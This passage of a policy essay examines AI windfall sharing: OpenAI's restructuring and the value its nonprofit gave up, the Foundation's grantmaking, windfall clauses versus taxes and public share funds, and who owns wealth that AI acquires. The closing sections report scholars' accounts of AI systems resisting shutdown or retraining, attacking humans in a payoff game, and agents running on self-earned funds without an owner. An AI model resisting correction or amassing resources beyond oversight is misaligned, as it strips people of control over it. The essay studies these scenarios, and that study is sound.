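The one public estimate of the real total is about $272 billion, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz cites from the financial columnist Matt Levine in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. This is close to the roughly $255 billion that investors and employees could have received under the terms Fortune reported in 2023. A total of $272 billion puts the break-even at $368 billion, or $441 billion after the first annual increase. Both are below OpenAI's valuation at closing.

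Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low even at the time, and the estimate leaves out later investors. The hypothetical $370 billion would be about right if those investors and the first increase had together added $100 billion to the caps.

### Why the chance of enormous profits matters

A valuation of $500 billion is roughly the average of what OpenAI would be worth across many possible futures, including some where it fails and others where it is worth trillions. The nonprofit's 26% stake is worth $130 billion however widely those outcomes vary, because it is a fixed share of the average. The spread greatly affects the value of the nonprofit's old claim, which could never fall below zero but had no upper limit.

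Suppose OpenAI had a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value would be $500 billion. The nonprofit's old claim under the cap would pay $9.63 trillion in the good case, so the claim's average value would be $482 billion.

Every row below describes a company with the same average value. The third column assumes caps of $370 billion and an immediate payout. The fourth assumes a payout in ten years, after the caps have grown, with all amounts discounted at 10% a year.

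| Chance of success | Value if it succeeds, in today's money | Old claim, paid now | Old claim, paid in ten years | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $500 billion | $130 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $315 billion | $58 billion | $130 billion |
| 25% | $2 trillion | $408 billion | $279 billion | $130 billion |
| 5% | $10 trillion | $482 billion | $456 billion | $130 billion |

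The nonprofit's old claim is always worth at least as much as its shares if the payout is immediate. If the payout takes ten years, the old claim is worth more only when the chance of success is below about 42%.

In 2025, OpenAI looked much more like the lower rows of the table than the top one. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited accounts that it had revenue of $13.07 billion that year and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Investors who valued the company at $500 billion were paying for a chance of much larger profits later, which is also when the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the cap would have paid most.

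### What the warrant adds

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. It expires after 15 years, which would be October 2040 if the period began at closing. If the share price has risen more than tenfold by then, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the number increases with the share price.

A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. Judging by the two funding rounds of 2026, the share price has already roughly doubled, so it would now need to grow by about 12% a year until 2040.

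OpenAI says the shares and warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. The claim depends on the warrant, since Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation at closing.

The published terms do not cover what happens if the price passes the mark in 2035 and falls back below it before 2040. They also do not mention dividends. If a share worth $100 at closing paid out $500 in dividends and was worth $900 in 2040, its owner would have $1,400, but the price would be only nine times its starting level, so the Foundation would get nothing extra. The full contract may adjust for this, but if it does not, OpenAI could pay its shareholders a windfall without triggering the warrant.

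The number of shares is also secret, so investors cannot work out how much the warrant would dilute their stakes (Rolfes, *An Eye on OpenAI*, 2026). The one clue to the warrant's size is that the Foundation had rights to OpenAI shares worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, the standard formula for pricing options gives a rough estimate of its size.

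The formula uses an interest rate, here 4%, and volatility, which measures how much the share price swings from year to year. With volatility of 50%, the right to buy a share in 15 years at ten times today's price is worth about 36% of today's price. Rights worth $26.8 billion would then cover new shares equal to about 14% of the company. The new shares would equal 24% of the company with volatility of 40%, and 10% with volatility of 60%.

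A warrant of any of these sizes would help only a little. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion in 2040 and had issued no other new shares, the Foundation would have between $2.9 trillion and $3.3 trillion, compared with $2.6 trillion without a warrant. The old claim would pay $9.63 trillion with fixed caps of $370 billion, or $4.3 trillion if the caps had grown for 15 years. Even if the warrant gave the Foundation every dollar of value above $5 trillion, it would have less than under the old claim with fixed caps.

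### Was it theft?

Mowshowitz calls the exchange a theft of more than $250 billion, and sees a plausible case for more than $500 billion. The whole company was valued at $500 billion at the time, including the nonprofit's claim, and the nonprofit kept $130 billion, so at that valuation it could not have lost more than $370 billion. A loss above $500 billion would require a more valuable company, such as one that goes public at $1 trillion, which Mowshowitz also considers.

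The lower figure is possible. With caps of $370 billion and an immediate payout, the nonprofit lost at least $250 billion if OpenAI's chance of success was below about a third. If the payout were ten years away and the caps grew in the meantime, the chance would have to be below about 14% for a loss that large.

The nonprofit's own board approved the deal and two attorneys general let it through, so "theft" is still the wrong word. The more useful complaint is that the board sold for too little. Transformer reports that, a week before the deal, Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with over half the shares. On the same assumptions, he was right if the chance of success was below 68% with an immediate payout, or below 28% with a ten-year wait. I think the ten-year wait is more realistic, and the chance of success was probably below 28% for a company that hoped to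 build AGI.

One critic, the writer Garrison Lovely, used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to calculate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion, almost all of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the old terms. Mowshowitz calls this calculation "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit is worth less than the one before. But he still thinks most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in scenarios where it makes more than $1 trillion.

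The Midas Project, a group critical of the restructuring, wrote that OpenAI may be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history because it gave up so much. When someone else objected online that the nonprofit was getting a low share, Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than the whole of Anthropic. The stake was also worth about a thousand times the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations, but the nonprofit could have made that gain and still accepted too little for what it gave up.

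The best defence of the exchange is that a charity should care about ordinary outcomes. If OpenAI ended up worth $300 billion, the old claim would probably have paid nothing, while the shares would be worth $78 billion. A charity with a single large asset has good reason to prefer a safer form of that asset, because its first $78 billion can do more good than another $78 billion would if it already had several trillion.

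This defence is weaker in the future the cap was designed for. If AI had replaced most human work, even trillions of dollars would provide little per person. Divided among eight billion people, $2.6 trillion comes to $325 each and $9.63 trillion to about $1,200.

The nonprofit also kept control rights, which none of these sums include. Mowshowitz is "reasonably happy" with those terms and thinks they matter more than the money if they last and the nonprofit uses them well. He doubts they will last, because a nonprofit that has given up financial rights may come under pressure to give up control too.

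### Would the old terms have starved OpenAI of money?

The exchange could have been good for the nonprofit even at a low price if it made the company much more valuable. OpenAI needed money. According to Zitron, it ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it cash, which was little more than one year's operating loss. Rolfes reports projections from February 2026 that OpenAI would use up $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027 and about $665 billion in total by 2030. It then raised about $133 billion in its two funding rounds of 2026.

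After two annual increases, Levine's estimate of the caps would be $392 billion. For the nonprofit's old claim to match the Foundation's present stake of about $276 billion, OpenAI would have to be worth $668 billion under the old terms, a little over half its November valuation. If the caps would have kept OpenAI's value below $668 billion, the nonprofit has gained so far. OpenAI had already reached $500 billion when the caps ended, but some of its investors had put in money on the condition that it restructure.

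Mowshowitz objects that needing new money was no reason to lift the caps on old investments. If OpenAI had kept those caps and sold the same uncapped shares at the same prices in 2026, the nonprofit's claim at the November valuation would be worth almost $400 billion more than its present stake.

He also dismisses the worry that investors would have demanded refunds, because people who had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would hardly ask for their money back at $500 billion. This argument is convincing for money already paid and safely in profit, but less so for investors who had promised more and could still withhold it, or for Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed. They could demand a share of the nonprofit's claim in return for agreeing, and the published documents do not show how hard the nonprofit bargained.

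### What the Foundation has done with the money

The Foundation can sell its shares now, a clear advantage over the old claim, which might have paid nothing for decades. Taylor made this point when he announced the deal, describing "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

So far the Foundation has given away very little of its wealth. EconoTimes reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and the $26.8 billion in share rights, about $167 billion in all. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it owned. Nearly all of that went to 208 American nonprofits for work such as training young people in technology, supporting veterans' mental health and teaching people about AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

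The Foundation has promised much more. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means technical protection against the risks of AI, but he set no deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that an advisory board including the labour leader Dolores Huerta had urged OpenAI to increase the nonprofit's resources significantly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Foundation said in March 2026 it would spend $1 billion that year, including on protection against biological threats. At that rate, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

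The Foundation does not appear to have published a total for the grants it approved in 2026. Inside Philanthropy (2026) lists $9.5 million in June from the Foundation's fund for community groups, with another $50 million planned for later in the year. Together these are about 6% of the $1 billion target, so most of it would have to come from the Foundation's health, jobs and resilience programmes.

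The law does not require the OpenAI Foundation to give money away faster. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on the Foundation's $167 billion. But the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, and public charities are exempt from that rule.

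The Foundation has some reasons to start slowly. It is still hiring, its OpenAI shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, and it has gained by waiting, since the share price has roughly doubled in a year. But lack of cash is a weak reason to keep grants small. At the November valuation, the Foundation could raise $1 billion by selling less than 0.1% of the company, and could fund the whole $25 billion commitment by selling about 9% of its stake.

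The Foundation's directors may be reluctant to sell much of its stake, because most of them also sit on the company's board and a large sale could unsettle investors before a stock market listing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits are also concerned about the Foundation's independence. Keeping the shares also puts charitable money at risk. If OpenAI's share price fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2.8 billion, nearly three times what it planned to spend in 2026.

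## Who should receive the money, and would a tax or a public fund do better?

A tax would collect money from an AI windfall more reliably than a pledge, but the country that imposed it would probably keep most of the proceeds. A pledge could pay people everywhere if someone set up a distributor that companies, governments and the public all trusted, but nobody has done that yet. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies began proposing public stakes in AI companies instead, which would mostly benefit Americans.

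### What makes a good distributor?

O’Keefe and colleagues set four tests for whoever distributes the money. One is effectiveness, which could mean doing the most good with each dollar or repairing the harms AI causes. These aims can send money to different people, because a dollar usually does the most good in a very poor country, while many of the workers who lose their jobs to AI may live in rich ones.

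Accountability means that the people in charge cannot divert the money to their friends or their own country. The report suggests requiring two people to approve each payment, publishing the reasons for major decisions and rewarding whistleblowers. Legitimacy means that the intended recipients have some say in how the distributor spends the money, perhaps through elections, international organizations or a right to sue. Finally, companies will not sign unless they find the distributor acceptable. They might want public credit for their gifts and some influence over the spending.

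The tests can conflict even over how to divide the money. If the $488 billion payment from the 2060 example were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, Tuvalu would get about $250,000 for each of its roughly 10,000 people, and India would get less than $2 a person. An equal split among ten billion people would give each about $49. Paying only the poorest billion would give them $488 each and probably do the most good, but everyone else might feel left out of a promise made to all humanity. One compromise in the report is to guarantee some spending in every country, possibly in proportion to its population.

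### Three possible designs

The 2020 report sketches three distributors. In each case the company pays the distributor automatically once it owes money.

| | Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Windfall Trust | AI for Good Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Projects that most improve people's lives for their cost | All living people, or all adults, as equal beneficiaries | Teams that use AI to pursue the UN's development goals |
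| Who decides | A panel of experts | Trustees | An oversight body, which could include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives |
| Who may object | Other panel members, and an outsider with a right to sue | Any beneficiary | The oversight body, and possibly an outsider with a right to sue |

Experts in fields such as public health and economics would run the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund. They could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries, and their colleagues could veto grants that looked suspicious. The fund might also cap the size of each grant to limit the damage from any one corrupt decision.

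The fund's most useful feature comes from the legal writer Geoffrey Manne, who calls it "contract plaintiffs". The fund's charter would give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglected its purpose. OpenAI's critics had no such right. The outside party would need a budget that the managers could not cut.

The Windfall Trust would treat everyone equally, and its beneficiaries could take the trustees to court. It could operate as several trusts in different countries, so that the company could stop paying any that a government seized. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the trust would count as a charity. If it were a charity, the right to sue might belong to attorneys general rather than beneficiaries, as it did with OpenAI's nonprofit.

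They also suggest that the trust could offer to buy the company or its assets. This would return some of the money to investors and might make them more willing to accept the pledge. But the company in the 2060 example would be worth about $50 trillion, so buying it would take a century of payments. The trust could afford only parts of the business, and it would have to avoid overpaying for them.

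The AI for Good Fund would divide its work among teams, such as one for health and one for infrastructure. A team working on unemployment could pay people for useful activities that no employer pays for, such as studying or helping in their communities. The company could donate AI services instead of cash, but only if a team asked for them. That limit is sensible, but the contract would also have to set a price for the services. Otherwise a company could deduct $1 billion from what it owes for software that cost it very little to provide.

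The expert fund would probably do more good per dollar than equal cash payments. The charity evaluator GiveWell found that cash is very effective at reducing poverty, but some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good for the same money. Cash payments to individuals also tend to leave public goods underfunded, and a universal payment goes to many people whom AI has not harmed. O’Keefe and colleagues therefore think a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, should be at most part of the plan.

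### Does a distributor exist yet?

An organization called the Windfall Trust exists, but it does not hand out windfall money. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the original plan for a fund, owned by all of humanity, that would pay the most vulnerable people first and eventually provide everyone with a minimum income. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

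The Windfall Trust now mainly helps governments prepare for the economic effects of AI. IACC's profile of its chief executive, *Adrian Brown*, calls it a "nonprofit policy accelerator". The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for governments to consider and says the organization wants to support preparedness plans for individual countries. The change makes sense because there is no windfall to distribute yet.

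Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is closer to having money to give away. The company has ruled out spending it on lobbying or political donations. But Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share* that the AI companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries or how open the process will be. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract". The fund clearly passes the test of acceptance by the company, which owns it. It is too early to judge the fund's effectiveness, and it would fail the test of legitimacy if the company chose all the beneficiaries itself.

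### Should the public get control as well as money?

A windfall clause shares a company's profits but leaves its owners in control of the AI. The owners could use the AI to influence elections or put millions of people out of work while still paying everything they owed. Even a distributor paid in shares instead of cash would gain no control, because O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that those shares carry no votes. They sympathize with this concern but treat control as a separate and harder question, and insist only that the public should have a say in how the money is spent.

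A contract can reasonably cover money and leave out control, since few companies would sign control away. But the money is then less secure, because the people who control the company also decide how much profit it reports and whether to sell the AI, which gives them many ways to avoid paying.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give a public fund half the shares in large American AI companies, including their voting rights. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use those votes to block decisions that harmed the public. Sanders said they could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

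In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would gain too much control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but a government that depended on AI dividends might still give the companies favourable contracts or weaker safety rules. The commissioners would also answer to politicians in one country, even though the AI could affect people everywhere.

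### How do the alternatives compare?

| | Windfall clause | National tax | Public fund with AI shares | Antitrust action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign | Every company the country can tax | Companies the law covers, or those that donate shares | Companies that break competition law |
| When payment starts | At profits of 0.1% of gross world product, with much higher rates above 1% | At whatever level of profit the law sets | The fund gets shares at once, but cash only when companies pay dividends | There may be no payment, though prices may fall |
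| Whether foreigners benefit | Yes, if the contract says so | Mainly through foreign aid | Only if the law includes them | Yes, if prices fall abroad too |
| Who can repeal it | The company and the distributor, by agreement | The legislature | The legislature, or the donors and the government if the terms allow | The legislature, while courts can narrow the law |

A tax has three large advantages over a private contract. It has more democratic authority, because an elected legislature decides who pays and how to spend the money. It also applies to companies that would never volunteer. And a government can audit accounts, seize assets and prosecute people who cheat, while a distributor has to sue to enforce the contract.

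A government could match the pledge without an unusually high tax rate. In the 2060 example, the company owes 9.8% of its profits. If all those profits were taxable in the United States, raising the federal corporate tax rate from 21% to about 31% would bring in the same amount. The new rate would still be lower than the 35% rate that applied until 2017.

O'Keefe and colleagues support taxation but want a pledge too. They doubt that governments would agree on a global tax, whereas a company could sign a contract by itself and would get more public credit for a gift than for paying its taxes. They also want the obligation in place before any company is rich enough to fight it.

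The argument for acting early applies to taxes as well. A legislature could copy the 2020 formula into law now, when almost every company would owe nothing. The tax would also bind rivals, so no company would lose investors to a competitor that had refused to sign a pledge. A company could later lobby to repeal the tax, but it could also lobby for a law cancelling its pledge. In 2020 a pledge seemed easier to achieve than a tax, but no AI company appears to have signed one since.

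The better argument for a pledge is that it can share the money globally. Voters are unlikely to support sending most of a national tax abroad. If the United States kept the $488 billion, it could give each of its roughly 340 million people about $1,400. Split among a world of ten billion, the same money would come to $49 each. Other countries would have to tax the company themselves, and many could not. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that countries that expect to gain from AI are less likely to take destabilizing actions, so sharing could benefit the company's home country too.

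Cheaper goods would not fully make up for this. The Windfall Trust points out in an article that smartphones are already common in some villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. AI could similarly make many services cheap in poor countries without building roads or power lines.

Some economic arguments against corporate taxes also apply to the pledge. Companies' profits eventually go to shareholders, including people with modest pensions, and workers may bear some of the cost through lower wages. Taxing rich shareholders directly would be better targeted. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, but still prefer to approach companies because there are fewer of them.

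### What have politicians and companies proposed?

Most of the recent American proposals involve shares in AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes a sovereign wealth fund, in which the government owns the assets and distributes the dividends, from universal basic capital, in which people own the assets themselves. A later government could cut a public dividend more easily than it could take shares from millions of people.

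| Proposal in 2026 | What companies or investors would give | Who would benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper, April | Contributions to a public wealth fund, with the amount left open | Every citizen | Ideas for discussion |
| President Trump's remarks, June | "Pieces" of AI companies, with the amount left open | The American public | Trump said he would meet the companies |
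| Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay, June | Taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax | People who need long-term income support | Suggested in case AI permanently reduces the demand for labour |
| Sanders's bill, June | 50% of their shares, once | Americans | Introduced, but unlikely to pass a Republican Congress |
| OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reported proposal, July | 5% of their shares | Americans, through a government fund | Reported talks with the White House |

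Sanders's bill is the most detailed. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and those with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from the rest. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

That payment looks hard to achieve soon. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. By comparison, Nvidia and Alphabet together would make about $472 billion a year in operating income at their latest pace.

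The threshold also gives companies a strong reason to stay small. According to Newsday, new AI companies would have to hand over shares once they reached it. A company could keep all its shares with sales of $199 million but lose half at $201 million. The windfall clause avoids this problem by using brackets, and Congress could likewise take a larger percentage of shares as a company grew.

Buying the shares instead would be hard. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that many companies could use a "poison pill", which typically lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one buyer's stake passes a limit, often 10% to 15%. If the American government seized shares, it might have to compensate the owners. Sanders's bill takes the shares as a tax, but the companies would probably argue in court that this was a seizure.

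Altman's proposal is much smaller. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he was suggesting the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's offer at 1% to 5% and says the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $9 a year.

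Trump has already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but in June there was no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Elon Musk has offered a private version of universal basic capital, promising one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America" next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

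A public fund would give people a stake before any company earned 1% of gross world product, and it would grow with the companies. But its value could also collapse. Futurism criticizes OpenAI's policy paper for tying people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. The paper suggests that the fund invest in a wide range of companies, including those that use AI, which partly answers the criticism. Sanders's fund would hold only AI shares. If those shares lost their value, it would cost the government nothing, but people who depended on the dividend would lose it.

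### Would antitrust action make a pledge unnecessary?

Breaking up a dominant AI company could stop one firm from earning a windfall, but under American law a monopoly is illegal only if the company gains or keeps it by unfair means. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if AI naturally favours one large producer, a company could dominate the market legally, and a windfall clause would be most useful in that case.

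When a monopoly raises prices, some customers stop buying and the rest pay more, which moves money from them to the company's owners. Antitrust action can reduce both harms by restoring competition. A windfall clause can return some of the owners' money to the public, but it does nothing for people who could not afford the product.

An antitrust breakup could also accidentally cancel most of the pledge, because several smaller firms would owe far less in total than one large one, even if the same shareholders owned them all. Any contract term that adds the firms' profits together should cover a court-ordered split as well as a voluntary one, perhaps until the firms have different owners.

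### Could a tax replace the pledge?

A tax could replace some or all of the pledge so that companies did not pay twice. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow this only for suitable taxes, such as a well-designed global tax with broad support. They do not want a poorly designed national tax to replace a working global pledge.

Suppose the company in the 2060 example owed $488 billion under the clause, and its home country introduced a windfall tax of $500 billion. If the contract let the company deduct the tax from its pledge dollar for dollar, the distributor would get nothing. The government could spend the whole $500 billion at home, and people in other countries would lose their entire claim. Without the deduction, the company would owe $988 billion, almost a fifth of its profits, on top of its ordinary taxes.

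A suitable tax is hard to describe decades before anyone proposes one. A precise definition might exclude a good tax that its drafters had not imagined, while the company's lawyers could exploit a vague one. If an independent global body decided instead, as the report suggests, the contract would have to specify who appointed its members, who paid them and whether the distributor could appeal. A company with trillions of dollars would have good reason to influence the members' decision.

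A simpler rule would deduct from the company's pledge only the tax money that went to the people the pledge was meant to help. If the government collected $500 billion in tax from the company and put $50 billion of it into a global programme, the pledge would fall by $50 billion. Auditors could check that more easily than a committee could judge whether a tax was legitimate. But the company would still pay twice on most of the money, so it might refuse to sign unless the contract also limited its total bill.

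### Do companies use pledges to ward off taxes?

A pledge cannot legally stop a government from taxing a company, but it could make politicians less interested in doing so. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make profits. Fortune (2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

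The case for the windfall clause gives this suspicion some support. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause is not a substitute for taxation, yet they list a lower risk of hostile government action among its benefits to companies. Companies may sign partly because they hope to pay less tax later. Altman's recent suggestion of 5% also fits the suspicion, since it is a tenth of what Sanders wants. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said Altman was "not enthusiastic" about his plan when they met.

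But the companies have not opposed all taxes. Amodei's essay suggests taxing AI companies, and OpenAI's policy paper includes taxes on automation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also suspects self-interest but takes the paper seriously because governments have produced so few ideas of their own. Still, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory", and endorsing a tax in general terms costs a company nothing. Supporting a particular bill that would cost it money would be better evidence that a company is willing to be taxed.

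There is no clear evidence that a pledge has prevented an AI tax, and few politicians would have had reason to give up a tax for a promise that pays almost nothing today. Under the 2020 formula, a signatory with Nvidia's profits would owe $1.8 billion a year. Raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would take about $3.1 billion from the same company, so a government that gave up even that small increase in return for the pledge would be making a bad deal. To reduce the risk that a pledge displaces a tax, the contract could forbid the company from lobbying against windfall taxes or citing its pledge as a reason to avoid them.

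## Can a voluntary pledge be the default rule for wealth acquired by AI?

A voluntary pledge cannot be a default rule by itself, because it binds only the companies that sign it. A default rule applies when people have made no other arrangement, as when the law decides who inherits from a person who left no will. A pledge could give lawmakers tested terms to copy, but someone with authority over the companies that did not sign would have to impose them.

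By default, the law lets an AI's owner keep the wealth the AI acquires, after paying any tax due. People can usually opt out of a legal default, as they do with inheritance rules when they write a will. But if sharing were the default for AI wealth, an owner who could opt out would do so as soon as there was something to share. The owner should therefore be able to replace that default only with terms accepted by someone acting for the beneficiaries.

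### What would a sharing default need?

A default rule for sharing would have to cover companies that signed nothing. The number of signatures can overstate a pledge's coverage. Suppose ten companies are competing for one windfall, and the leader has a 55% chance of winning it and the others have 5% each. If everyone except the leader signs, nine of the ten companies have made the pledge, but there is a 55% chance that the winner owes nothing. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every competitor signs, but a default rule would have to work without that assumption. A profit cap covers even less, because it limits only the returns of one company's investors.

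The rule would also have to take effect in time. A windfall clause applies to each year's profits separately, so it largely exempts a fortune that builds up steadily. If world output stayed at its 2026 level, a company that earned just under 1% of it every year for ten years would collect about $12.6 trillion and owe about $114 billion, or 0.9% of its profits. A profit cap applies to total payouts over many years, so it would probably cover this company. But it would fail if the cap rose as quickly as OpenAI's reportedly could, or if the company never paid anything out.

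A default rule would need someone who can enforce it without the payer's permission. The windfall clause meets this requirement best, because the distributor has a contract and can sue. OpenAI's nonprofit owned the residual but agreed to exchange it. But companies that sign nothing have no distributor to sue them, so a default rule would need an enforcer that already exists, such as a tax office or a public trustee.

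Finally, the obligation would have to survive a change of owner. A windfall clause binds the company, not its AI, so a buyer of the AI that has not signed the clause owes nothing. A profit cap is part of each investor's stake, so anyone who buys the stake also takes on the cap. But the cap does not bind a company that buys the AI, and a recapitalization can remove it.

Maritime law offers a better model. When a ship causes harm and its owner is far away or hidden behind other companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest treating some AI agents similarly. A duty to share wealth could likewise attach to an AI's assets, whoever owned them. Unlike a ship, however, an AI could have copies that keep running after a court seizes one of them, so it would usually be more useful to seize the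 money.

### Three kinds of AI-acquired wealth

Windfall clauses and profit caps were designed for the profits that developers make by selling AI. But users also make money with AI, and an AI agent may acquire resources by its own actions.

Users of AI could gain much more from it than its developer earns in profit. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this by letting companies that use AI sign the clause too, but most users would be too small to owe anything. Sharing the gains matters less when they are already spread among many owners, but most of those owners might still live in rich countries.

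Wealth that an agent acquires itself is harder to cover with a pledge, because there may be no company to sign one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a program that collects news stories, sells them as a newsletter and adjusts its prices to demand. With automated payments, it could pay its own server fees and keep running even if everyone lost track of who owned it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats systems that acquire, manage and spend resources by themselves as a new class of AI, and describes how today's agents might become economically independent.

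### Who owns what an AI agent acquires?

Under current law, an AI agent's earnings belong to its owner. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are property and cannot make enforceable contracts. If an AI earns something from a bargain, its owner can take it.

Fagan reaches a similar result through accession, the rule that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. Suppose a company builds a tool that searches patent records for gaps between inventions, and tells it to make a profit. Without being asked, the tool creates a second AI that sells medical software based on discoveries the company does not know about. Fagan would give the second AI and its profits to the company, because the company made them possible and would invest less if it expected to lose them. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, has suggested that nobody owns an AI that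 another AI creates without instructions.

If nobody can trace an AI to its owner, Fagan would assign ownership based on where the AI is running. An AI on a company's private servers would belong to that company. One on a public cloud service would belong to the first person to decrypt it and take control, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Fagan argues by analogy because no dispute has yet arisen, Fagan notes, over who owns an AI that another AI created.

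Some American lawmakers want to set the rule by statute. A bill in the Ohio Legislature, H.B. 469, would bar AI systems from owning property and attribute their assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. Those could be three different companies, and the bill's official summary gives no order of priority among them. The bill also covers assets that an AI only manages, so read literally it could attribute a bank customer's savings to whoever runs the AI that invests them. An Ohio House committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025, and Fox News reports that Missouri legislators have introduced a similar ban on ownership by AI.

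Company law may leave a gap that would let an AI run a limited liability company after every human has left, and the company could own what the AI earned. American corporations need human directors, but a limited liability company can continue for a while after its last member leaves. Fagan cites a model statute that limits this period to 90 days, while New York allows 180 days or whatever period the company's own agreement sets.

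None of these rules requires anyone to share. Fagan even argues against dividing the profits between the company and the AI it created, because full ownership gives the company the strongest reason to invest. But an owner can hold the whole asset and still owe part of its income to others. One of Fagan's reasons for assigning every AI an owner is to make sure somebody pays the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a duty to share only very unlikely profits should barely affect investment today.

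### Should AI systems own property themselves?

Salib and Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. Their main reason is human safety. They expect such systems to have some goals that people do not share, so owners will want to shut them down or retrain them, and the systems will want to resist. They illustrate the conflict with made-up payoffs:

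| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract in the usual way, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If the AI can keep what it earns, both sides have a reason to preserve the relationship.

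In their example of a small trade, each side gains 2 points. A surprise attack gains 2,000 points more than peace, so just over 1,000 expected trades would make peace the better choice, ignoring any discount for delay. On these numbers, trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because a side that expected an attack would get nothing by staying peaceful and would still do better to attack.

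The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* also argues on economic grounds that workers who cannot keep their earnings have little reason to work hard or invent anything. It cites a study which found that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised the country's total output by almost 18%. The comparison holds only if AI systems have goals that money could help them pursue. Serfs wanted better lives, but an AI that cared only about its assigned task might work just as well without pay.

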